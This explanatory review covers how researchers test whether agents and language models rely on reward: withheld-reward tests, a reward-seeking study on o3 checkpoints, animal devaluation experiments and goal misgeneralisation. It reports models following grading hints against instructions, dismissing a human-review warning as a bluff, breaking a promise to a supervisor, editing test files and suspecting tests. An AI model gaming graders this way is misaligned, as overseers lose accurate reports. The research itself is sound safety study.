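To settle the disagreement, researchers could give GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3.5-9B the same past attempts from the Game of 24 and the unseen abstracts. Only the scores would vary between conditions (true, deleted, shuffled or flipped), and researchers would measure the quality of the next attempt. Repeating this with longer histories, and with and without written reasoning, would show which of these differences matters. If true scores still had no advantage on the unseen abstracts, that would be strong evidence against Song and colleagues' explanation, because the model has almost nothing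 else to guide it on that task.

### Feedback on a Rubik's Cube

A language model can also receive rewards during a single attempt. In *CubeBench*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve a Rubik's Cube by writing code that turned its sides. After each turn, the code could return a progress reward equal to the change in a score, such as the number of stickers in their correct places. Turning a side and then turning it back therefore earned no net reward, as with undiscounted potential-based shaping.

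The short puzzles were one to four turns from solved. Models received the cube's state as text, as a flat picture of all six faces, or as a view they could change, showing one face or one corner. The table gives GPT-5's success rates.

| Progress reward | Text | Flat picture | One face | One corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Completed faces | 85% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
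| Correct stickers | 65% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Estimated distance to solution | 50% | 45% | 65% | 30% |

The reward helped with every kind of picture, probably because it supplied information that GPT-5 had trouble getting from the image. With text, the model already had the exact position of every sticker and could calculate the sticker score itself. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback sometimes conflicted with GPT-5's own search strategy. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 puzzles per condition. If so, the fall from 75% to 65% is a difference of only two puzzles, and even the fall to 50% could be due to chance.

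Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model on this benchmark, rose from 5% to between 10% and 25% with text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve with text under any of the rewards.

On puzzles 8 to 20 turns from solved, all three models scored zero with and without feedback. A withheld-reward test is uninformative at that level, because a model that never succeeds cannot do worse without the reward. On text puzzles, planning was the main obstacle. GPT-5 solved at least 95% of the long text puzzles when Gao and colleagues gave it a program that could find solutions.

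These models all date from 2025, and newer ones can do much better on a related task. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which models had one chance to write a complete Rubik's Cube solver. Both Fugu models and one of three competing models wrote programs that solved all 300 scrambled cubes, and the other two models' programs crashed. The test had no progress reward, so it does not show whether newer models still benefit from one.

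### Two readings of unchanged performance

If a model does equally well after an evaluator deletes the scores from its prompt, it may know the task well enough not to need them. For example, a model that can see that a program fails on an empty list can fix the program without a low score. But the model may also never have used the scores, and may have improved by imitating its earlier attempts or simply by making more attempts.

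Kwon and colleagues' results fit the second reading better. A model that relied on its own knowledge of the task should not become more likely to copy a bad program just because it is in the prompt. The scores also contained useful information, since showing the model the highest-scoring attempts led to better results than showing it the lowest-scoring ones. But the model gained little from seeing the scores as numbers beside the attempts.

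A control task can help distinguish the readings for other models. Suppose a model must find a secret number from 1 to 100, and its score after each guess is minus the distance to that number. If it guesses 50 and scores −20, the answer is 30 or 70, so it needs at most two more guesses. Without scores it can only go through the numbers, which takes 50.5 guesses on average. A model that finds the number quickly can use rewards in its prompt. If its coding is just as good without scores, it probably does not need them for coding, though it may still ignore them there. If a model cannot find the number even with true scores, there is little reason to think it was using the reward in the coding task.

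The control removes only the scores in the prompt, not any beliefs the model formed in training about what graders reward.

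## Changing what a language model believes is rewarded

A language model may act on what it expects a grader to reward even when its prompt contains no score. For example, reinforcement learning can teach it that automated tests usually decide whether its code counts as a success. The weights store that expectation, so deleting the scores from a prompt does not remove it. Researchers can try to change the expectation to find out how much it affects behaviour.

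*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, describes changing what a language model believes is rewarded. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that assigns rewards in training, one that marks a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

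By this definition, a model that earns high rewards is not necessarily a reward-seeker. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of a model that has memorised a good action for every training environment. A reward-seeker is also hard to tell from a model that does what its users want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want. To distinguish them, researchers need the model to believe that the grader rewards something different from what the users want.

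### Telling the model in its prompt

The easiest way to create a disagreement is to state one in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this with short Python tasks. The prompt stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second version swapped the preferences. The prompts also told the models to consider each party's wishes, because without that instruction the models often ignored those wishes.

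The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run before any safety training. Both leaned towards the grader's style, but which leaned further depended on where in the prompt the conflict between grader and users appeared. When it was in the user's message, swapping the preferences changed the early checkpoint's style by 56 percentage points and the late one's by 69. When it was in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint changed more. For GPT-5.5, a later model, adding a short prefix that labelled the task "subtle_bug" changed gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

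One likely reason is that models distrust claims in their prompts. GPT-5.5 wrote in one response: "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". A model that suspects a trap may ignore the stated preference and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. The o3 checkpoints rarely expressed such a suspicion and then acted on it, but their reasoning about the evaluation was often so long and tangled that the researchers could not tell what determined the answer.

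Højmark and colleagues also distrusted the prompt results because the results did not show the rise in reward-seeking they expected over training. That is a weak reason by itself, since they were trying to find out whether reward-seeking rises. A better reason is that the results depended on small changes to the prompt.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) records suspicion directly. A user claims to be one of the assistant's graders, and a second model reads the assistant's private reasoning and notes whether the assistant suspects that the claim is false or that the conversation is a test.

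### The odd-number game

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a simple conflict between instructions and reward. The prompt tells the model to give an even number but includes a grading hint indicating a reward for an odd one. The "gaming rate" is the share of responses that follow the hint.

The late o3 checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than both the early checkpoint and the released version of o3, although the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Over training, the model also became more likely to follow the hint when the field was named "score" or "grade" instead of "reward". This did not happen with "cost" or "loss", so the model was not just following any conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding the hint entirely in its written reasoning.

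Other versions of the prompt discouraged following the hint. One described it as misaligned, and others made it increasingly clear that the researchers did not want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. It responded somewhat when told that a certain percentage of responses would be checked, but it sometimes gamed the task even when a check was almost certain. When warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model often persuaded itself to treat the warning as a bluff.

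The researchers therefore caution against assuming that a model believes what the prompt tells it. If a prompt warned that odd numbers lead to shutdown and the model answered 7, it would not necessarily have chosen to be shut down, because it might not have believed the warning. The game measures how biased the model is towards one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt, and how that bias changes over training.

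The trend may also be specific to this game. Højmark and colleagues ran five additional prompt tests, including an even-or-odd task. The early checkpoint appeared more reward-seeking on two tests, the late checkpoint did on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

The released o3's lower gaming rate is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gave the model safety training after the late checkpoint, and one of the researchers wrote in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that it is unclear how much this training removed the tendency to game and how much it only masked it.

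### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In their main method, Højmark and colleagues finetune the model (train it further) on invented documents that present the claim as fact, instead of putting the claim in the prompt. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose two coding styles that exclude each other. One pair was list comprehensions, which build a list in a single Python expression, and for-loops, which add the items one at a time. The other pairs were single and double quotation marks, and code that handles errors and code that stops when something goes wrong.
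2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader. The options were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.
3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents on each side's preference, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one invented video script, an engineer explains that code with consistent comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents never describe AI models acting on these preferences, since the finetuned model might simply imitate them.
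4. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops. Finetune a second copy on the reverse.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other prefers ¬f) − R(grader prefers ¬f, other prefers f)

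f is one style, ¬f is its opposite, and R is the share of programs in style f. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 of 100 programs and the second in 30. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users might have rates of 30 and 80, for a gap of −50. If the model ignored both, its rates would be about the same, perhaps 55 and 55, for a gap of zero. The gap would also be zero if the model followed each side equally often.

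The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only a few points closer to that limit. An increase from 30% to 80% is 50 points and a log-odds gap of 2.23. An increase from 90% to 99% is only 9 points but a gap of 2.40.

Changing a single belief would not show whom the model is trying to please. If a model learns only that the grader prefers comprehensions and begins to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This problem arose in early experiments. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents in which an EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions to please the leadership. Documents about one style may also make the model use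 that style just by bringing it to mind. The two-copy design addresses this by giving each copy about as much text in favour of one style as the other.

### Models with known preferences

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. For comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the users.

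The result for the user-pleasing version was less convincing, because it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other coding evaluations. Compared with the original gpt-oss-120b, training had moved the gap towards the users on all four evaluations. The method therefore detected the direction of the change, but on those three evaluations it did not identify which authority the model had learned to please.

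Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, that had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On the short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had become more sensitive to graders in general, beyond learning one way to cheat. Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model had become more strongly reward-seeking than its Kimi model.

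### Changes over o3's training

In the main experiment, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run, one for each combination of six authority pairs, three style pairs and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. The average grader gap was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to whoever appeared in its documents.

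The growth was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises the estimated probability of any growth ranged from 60% to 81%, depending on the opposing authority. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

Coding style has little to do with alignment, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one evaluation, a model needs a restricted editing tool to complete a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

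| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Believing that graders reward completion therefore did not make it noticeably less honest, while believing that they reward honesty made it much more honest. One explanation is that it already expected graders to reward completion. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty and promises. A second evaluation, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

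Later checkpoints might just use the documents more. All four checkpoints recalled the preferences about equally well when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned them more often while coding. On ten of the evaluations, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but on each of those ten evaluations this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

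The checkpoints' reasoning also mentioned the grader's preferences almost exclusively. This brings back some of the ambiguity that the second belief was meant to remove, because a model that does not think of the users' preference may assume that users agree with the grader. But selective recall may also be a sign of reward-seeking. Each of the three versions of gpt-oss-120b best recalled the preferences of the authority it had learned to please.

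### Reversing a belief or removing an input

The withheld-reward test and the grader-gap method both change the reward signal and keep the task the same. But reversing a model's belief about what is rewarded can show that it depends on reward even when there is no score to remove, so a model that ignores the scores in its prompt could still have a large grader gap. Reversal also allows a more specific prediction, as it did in Hubinger's 2019 proposal, because a model that follows the grader should switch styles, whereas a model that loses its score could respond in many ways.

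The disadvantage of this method is that finetuning changes the model's weights. The withheld-reward test runs the same network twice, but the grader gap compares two finetuned networks to draw conclusions about the original. The finetuning can weaken the tendency researchers are trying to measure. In a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b sided with their chosen authority 67% to 72% of the time before they learned from the documents and 37% to 46% afterwards, although it remained their clear favourite. After finetuning, Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model did, but it passed a deliberately impossible test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated tasks.

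Neither coding style is more correct than the other, so a consistent switch is good evidence of whose preference the model follows. But the wrong quotation marks in a program do most users little harm, and a model that follows the grader's preference on such matters might not do so when the user would be harmed. The honesty results are more worrying in this respect, but they come from two scenarios and a single training run.

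The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or want to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Finally, the method works only if the model believes the documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for doubts and found one in which a model considered that the information might be a red herring, but the search could not detect unexpressed doubts. In reply to a question about the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily notice that the claims conflict with everything else they know. A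 gap of zero in such a model could mean that what graders reward does not affect its behavior, or that it never believed the documents.

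## Animals and people tested without reward

Psychologists have long tested trained animals without rewarding them. Unlike a frozen policy, an animal keeps learning, so food earned during the test could change the behaviour the psychologist wants to measure.

### Testing in extinction

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and a psychologist wants to know whether it presses because it expects the food. The psychologist can make the food unpleasant and see whether the rat presses less. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat has to act on what it learned earlier. If food still arrived, the rat might stop only because each rewarded press brought an unpleasant mouthful. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, give the same reason for withholding drinks in a human version of the test.

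Psychologists call testing without reward "testing in extinction." The test has to be short, because an animal that gets no food learns that pressing no longer produces it. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave 41 mice two ten-minute tests without reward on consecutive days. Among the hungriest mice, one group's pressing fell from 9.0 presses a minute in the first test to 4.3 in the second, and another's from 12.9 to 7.1.

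A Q-learning agent's estimates also fall when every reward is zero, and the old estimates are lost, but an animal seems to keep the original memory. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes how a learned response to a signal can return after extinction. The response can return after a delay, after the animal meets the signalled event again, or when the animal goes back to where it first learned. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) uses the term "spontaneous recovery" for actions that return after a break. An animal that has stopped pressing may therefore still know how to get food.

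### Making the food less valuable

Withholding the food does not by itself show why an animal presses a lever, so psychologists also change what the food is worth to the animal. This method, called outcome devaluation, dates from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), which used a three-stage procedure.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing.
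2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after eating it. For the experimental group this was the food from the lever, and for the control group it was the other food.
3. Both groups returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the experimenters counted presses.

The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. Illness alone can't explain this, because the control rats had been ill too, and a later test confirmed that they had an aversion about as strong. Pressing the lever had never given the experimental rats food they already disliked, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant.

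Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. If a rat presses just as much for food it would now refuse, they call the pressing a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action regardless of the expected food. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes a follow-up by Adams in which moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained far more kept pressing.

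Habits can form sooner under an interval schedule than under a ratio schedule. A ratio schedule gives food after a certain number of presses, so the animal gets food sooner by pressing faster. Pressing faster brings little extra food under an interval schedule, because a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward.

Long training does not always produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The rats trained with the tone had earned food during only about half of the tones. When every tone brought at least one reward, a habit did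 form. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once its reward becomes predictable. An unexpected reward or a new setting can also make habitual behaviour goal-directed again.

Devaluation only works as a test if the animal knows that the food has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Making the rats ill once, straight after a session, reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, the first action became less frequent only if the rats had tasted the sugar solution again before the test. Without that taste, a rat could keep performing the first action because it hasn't learned the new value, and a psychologist could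 mistake this for a habit.

The psychologist can avoid making the animal ill by letting it eat its fill of the food just before the test, and of a different food on the comparison day. Chevée and colleagues did this with sugar solution, which their mice had earned by pressing, and ordinary chow. All four groups of mice pressed slightly more after the sugar than after the chow, including those trained on ratio schedules, which usually favour goal-directed behaviour. Mice given a free choice afterwards preferred whichever food they had not just eaten, which showed that the sugar had lost value. But the order of the tests affected pressing far more than the type of food did, and the large drop in pressing from the first day to the second may have hidden a small effect of devaluation.

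### Two days of training or seven

A recent mouse experiment reduced that problem by retraining the animals between tests. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) wanted a task in which a microscope could follow individual brain cells as a habit formed, so they held each mouse's head still while it pressed a lever with its forelimbs. A rewarded press produced a one-second tone and a drop of chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. Pressing a second lever had no effect.

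All sessions lasted an hour. At first every press earned a reward, until the mouse had pressed 50 times in a session on two consecutive days, which took 5.2 days on average. The mice then spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds before moving to one averaging 30 seconds, on which the limited-training group spent two days and the extended-training group spent seven.

Before each devaluation test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access to a drink. On one day the drink was the flavour it had earned by pressing, and on another it was the other flavour. Half the mice had the two days in the opposite order. In the test, the mouse had ten minutes with the levers, without drink or tone. Between the two test days, each mouse had a day off and then retrained until it was pressing at 80% or more of its earlier rate.

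The researchers also calculated a devaluation index, which is the number of presses on the devalued day divided by the total for both days. A mouse that pressed 20 times after its own flavour and 60 times after the other would score 0.25. A score of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference.

In a later test, called omission, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the wait, so the best strategy was not to press the lever. The next day the mice had another ten minutes without reward. The table shows the results for 27 mice, one of which missed the omission tests.

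| Measure | Limited training | Extended training | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses after own flavour, compared with the other flavour | Fewer (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Difference between groups: F(1,25) = 29.57, p < 0.0001 |
| Devaluation index | Lower | Closer to 0.5 | t(25) = 4.98, p < 0.0001 |
| Presses during omission | Fewer | More | t(24) = 3.48, p = 0.0019 |
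| Drinks received during omission | More | Fewer | t(24) = 4.40, p = 0.0002 |
| Presses without reward the next day | Fewer | More | t(24) = 3.55, p = 0.0016 |

The first row gives the strongest evidence of habit because it directly compares the effect of devaluation between the groups. A non-significant result in the extended-training group alone could have been due to too few mice.

Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to reduce activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies linked to habits. Extensively trained mice whose striatum responded to the drug pressed less after devaluation (p = 0.0145), whereas control mice with the same training did not (p = 0.26). The treatment also reduced pressing during omission. The first analysis included some of the control mice, so the two results are not fully independent.

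Persistence is hard to interpret. In the last row of the table, the extensively trained mice kept trying for the drink when none came, but that doesn't necessarily mean they wanted it more. They had also pressed about as much when they were full of that flavour as when they were full of the other.

Persistence can also vary for reasons unrelated to habit. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had earned food at a high rate in one part of each session and at a low rate in another. When food was withheld, their responding declined less in the high-rate part, both in 12 rats for which the food had been devalued and in 12 for which it had not. But devaluation greatly reduced responding in both parts, so the more persistent behaviour was also goal-directed.

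### Five attempts to create habits in people

Researchers have found it harder to create habits by repetition in people than in animals. In a study of 31 participants, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to find such an effect, including two final experiments that attempted to replicate the 2009 study.

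| Experiment | People | Training compared | What lost its value | Effect of training on sensitivity to devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Avoiding a shock to one wrist | Not significant (p = 0.19) |
| 1B | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Avoiding a noise in one ear | Not significant (p = 0.062) |
| 2 | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal | Some of the coins in a game | Not significant (p = 0.21) |
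| 3A | 64 | One day or three | A snack eaten to fullness | Not significant (F < 1) |
| 3B | 51 | One day or three | A snack eaten to fullness | None found |

In the first experiment, a square on the left or right of a screen warned of a mild shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing a pedal on the same side prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told participants it was safe. They also stopped the shocks to the other wrist, but did not mention this. Participants cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by only 2% on the other.

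It was sensible for participants to keep pressing the pedal on the connected side during the test. They were pressing to avoid a shock, so when no shock came, the pressing seemed to be working. Only the difference between the two sides showed that their behaviour was both persistent and goal-directed.

The second experiment came closest to finding an effect, but its most extensively trained group was no less sensitive to devaluation than its least trained group. The amount of practice differed much more between groups in the first replication, where the one-day group averaged 1,897 presses and the three-day group averaged 8,642. That replication also used an interval schedule, which should favour habits, but both groups still pressed less for the snack they had just eaten.

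These experiments show that a few days of practice does not reliably produce a habit in the laboratory, but they are not strong evidence that repetition has no effect. A Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect of training in the coin game and the first replication, but was nearly neutral for the two avoidance experiments. The training was also brief compared with the years of repetition behind many everyday habits.

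A devaluation test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so a person can fail to adjust after devaluation either because a habit is strong or because they make poor use of what they know about outcomes. Several studies had found such failures in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one explanation was that these people form habits too easily. De Wit and colleagues argue that their own results fit better with weak goal-directed control.

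### Children following a trail of apples

In most of these tests, the experimenter withholds the food or drink that was the purpose of the behaviour. A study of children comes closer to withholding a shaping reward, because it removes rewards along the way but keeps the goal. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed the experiment, described in *Exploring Exploration*, to compare children aged four to six with reinforcement-learning agents in the same three-dimensional mazes. The children moved through the mazes with a specially built controller.

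In the dense-reward condition, a trail of apples first led the children to the goal. The apples then disappeared, and the children had to find the goal again in the same place. Finally, the experimenters blocked the main route, and the children searched once more. Children in the sparse-reward condition first explored without apples, then did the same two searches. The experimenters repeated the sequence in a second maze. They planned to test 60 children.

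Kosoy and colleagues expected the apples to help children in the second stage, because they could repeat their earlier route, and to slow them down in the third, because they would have explored less of the maze. In the preliminary data, children with apples did explore less, but they did no worse for it once the route was blocked. The paper gives no figures for this result, and its statements about how agents would behave are predictions.

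Success in the second stage doesn't show whether a child remembers where the goal is or only a series of turns, since either memory is enough. Blocking the route makes the series of turns useless, but a child could still succeed by searching the maze again from the start, so the number of steps matters too.

The surprising result may also have an explanation unrelated to how children respond to rewards. The first maze in the sparse condition had a goal according to the main text, but none according to the detailed description of the method. If it had none, the children with apples began the later stages already knowing where the goal was, which could have made up for their exploring less.

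Rat experiments have tested more directly whether an animal learns a place or a turn. Smith and Graybiel describe a cross-shaped maze in which a rat starts in the south arm and learns to turn right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat that has learned the food's location turns left into the east arm, while one that has learned the movement turns right into the west arm. Trained rats often go to the east arm, but overtrained rats may repeat the right turn.

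### What carries over to artificial agents

Researchers link the two kinds of animal behaviour to two kinds of learning algorithm. A model-free algorithm, such as Q-learning, stores a value for each action based on past rewards, so it needs new experience before it responds to a change in what an outcome is worth. A model-based algorithm predicts where each action leads and uses the outcome's present value, so it can respond at once.

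Friedel and colleagues gave 18 men both a devaluation test and a planning task to see whether the two measures were related. In the planning task, a first choice usually led to one pair of options and sometimes to another, and the second choice could earn money. When an unusual transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, while a model-based learner switches to the other first choice, which more often leads to the rewarded pair. Men who planned more also tended to be more goal-directed after devaluation. The evidence is thin because exclusions left at most 14 men for the comparison.

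The withheld-reward test and the extinction test both remove a source of feedback to find out what earlier training left behind. But a frozen policy learns nothing from the missing reward, so an evaluator can run thousands of episodes without the behavior fading, which limits a mouse's test to ten minutes. Persistence also means even less in a frozen policy than in an animal, because a policy with no memory and no reward input could not reduce its pressing in the omission test, however well it had learned the original task.

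Agents that adapt through their memory, such as the network of Duan and colleagues, are more like animals in that they may change their behaviour as unrewarded steps accumulate, so the order and length of the tests matter. An evaluator can reset the agent's memory between tests. Manusky and colleagues had to retrain their mice, and even after retraining, each mouse had already been through one test.

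Devaluation tests are harder to apply to reinforcement-learning agents. A rat starts the test already full or with a new dislike of the food, but a frozen policy without a reward input has no comparable way to learn that an outcome has lost its value. If an evaluator changed the reward at the corridor's goal from 10 to −10, the agent would still walk there. Calling this a habit would be misleading, because the agent had no information about the change.

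A fair version needs an agent that observes what each outcome is currently worth. For example, an agent might choose between routes to food and water while observing how hungry and thirsty it is. The evaluator could then set its thirst to zero and see whether it stops taking the route to water. But if the agent was often in that state during training, it might have learned a separate response for it. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no such practice, because they acquired their aversion after learning to press. The evaluator should likewise use a combination of route and need that the agent never encountered in training.

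## Withholding the reward and moving the goal together

Evaluators often can't change what a goal is worth to an artificial agent, but they can usually move it. Moving the goal can distinguish an agent that looks for it from one that has memorised a route, which withholding the reward alone can't do.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is the coin game that OpenAI cites. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so they could not succeed by memorising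 a few sequences of moves.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened in all ten training runs, which used different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

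The policy's only input was the image of the game, so withholding the reward would not have affected it. On the original levels it would have passed the withheld-reward test easily.

An agent running to the end of a level hits some coins by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often, which means the coin had some influence on them.

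"Run to the end" could still mean either going right or going to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times and went through every time, so the policy had learned to go right. The critic, which predicts future reward, had instead learned to give its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Other tasks need more variety. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else.

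They also proved why this can happen. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. Training methods that selected levels where the mouse fell far short of the best possible return worked better. In this maze, they all succeeded when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

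The same arithmetic applies to evaluation. If an evaluator moves the goal in only 1% of test episodes and reports one overall success rate, a mouse that ignores the cheese can still score 99%. The evaluator therefore needs to report a separate success rate for the episodes with a moved goal.

### Four conditions instead of two

An evaluator can combine both changes by testing the agent with the reward shown or withheld and the goal in its usual place or moved. The table gives invented success rates for four agents that take the reward as an input. The evaluator withholds the reward by replacing it with zeros.

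| Agent | Shown, usual place | Withheld, usual place | Shown, moved | Withheld, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Reward-follower | 95% | 12% | 93% | 11% |
| Memorised route | 95% | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Mixed | 95% | 92% | 90% | 10% |

The goal-seeker reads the goal's position from its observations and heads for it. The reward-follower keeps going in any direction that brings positive rewards. The third agent repeats the route it learned in training. The mixed agent follows its usual route but starts steering by the reward if it receives negative rewards for moving away from the goal.

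The last two agents both pass the simple withheld-reward test, which uses only the first two columns. Moving the goal while still showing the reward exposes the agent that memorised a route, but the mixed agent passes that test too. It fails only when the evaluator makes both changes at once. Withholding the reward lowers its score by 3 percentage points when the goal is in its usual place and by 80 points when the goal has moved. Running the two tests separately would therefore miss its dependence on the reward.

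The result also depends on what replaces the shaping reward. If the replacement is a penalty of −1 on every step, the mixed agent might abandon its route even with the goal in its usual place. Its second score would then fall, and it would look more like a reward-follower.

When the goal moves, the shaping reward must move too, so that the agent gets points for approaching the new position. If the reward still led to the old position, an agent that follows the reward would go there, and the evaluator could mistake it for one that had memorised the route.

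Two conditions are enough for a policy with no reward input, such as the one in CoinRun. For an agent with memory, the evaluator should reset the memory before each condition. If the goal is hidden, the evaluator should compare the success rate in the fourth condition with that of a good blind search.

Recording where the agent goes when it fails also helps to explain the failure. An agent that goes straight to the goal's old position has probably memorised a place or a route, whereas one that gets stuck may be unable to handle the new layout.

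### A guide that leaves

In a similar test, the guide was another player instead of a reward. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built a three-dimensional game in which players visit a set of spheres in a repeating order. A correct sphere usually gives +1 and a wrong one −1. The order and positions change between episodes, and either direction round the cycle is correct. With five spheres, an order chosen at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The agent can follow an expert, usually a scripted bot, that knows the order.

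To measure what the agent gets from the expert, the researchers compared its scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, the measure is

½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

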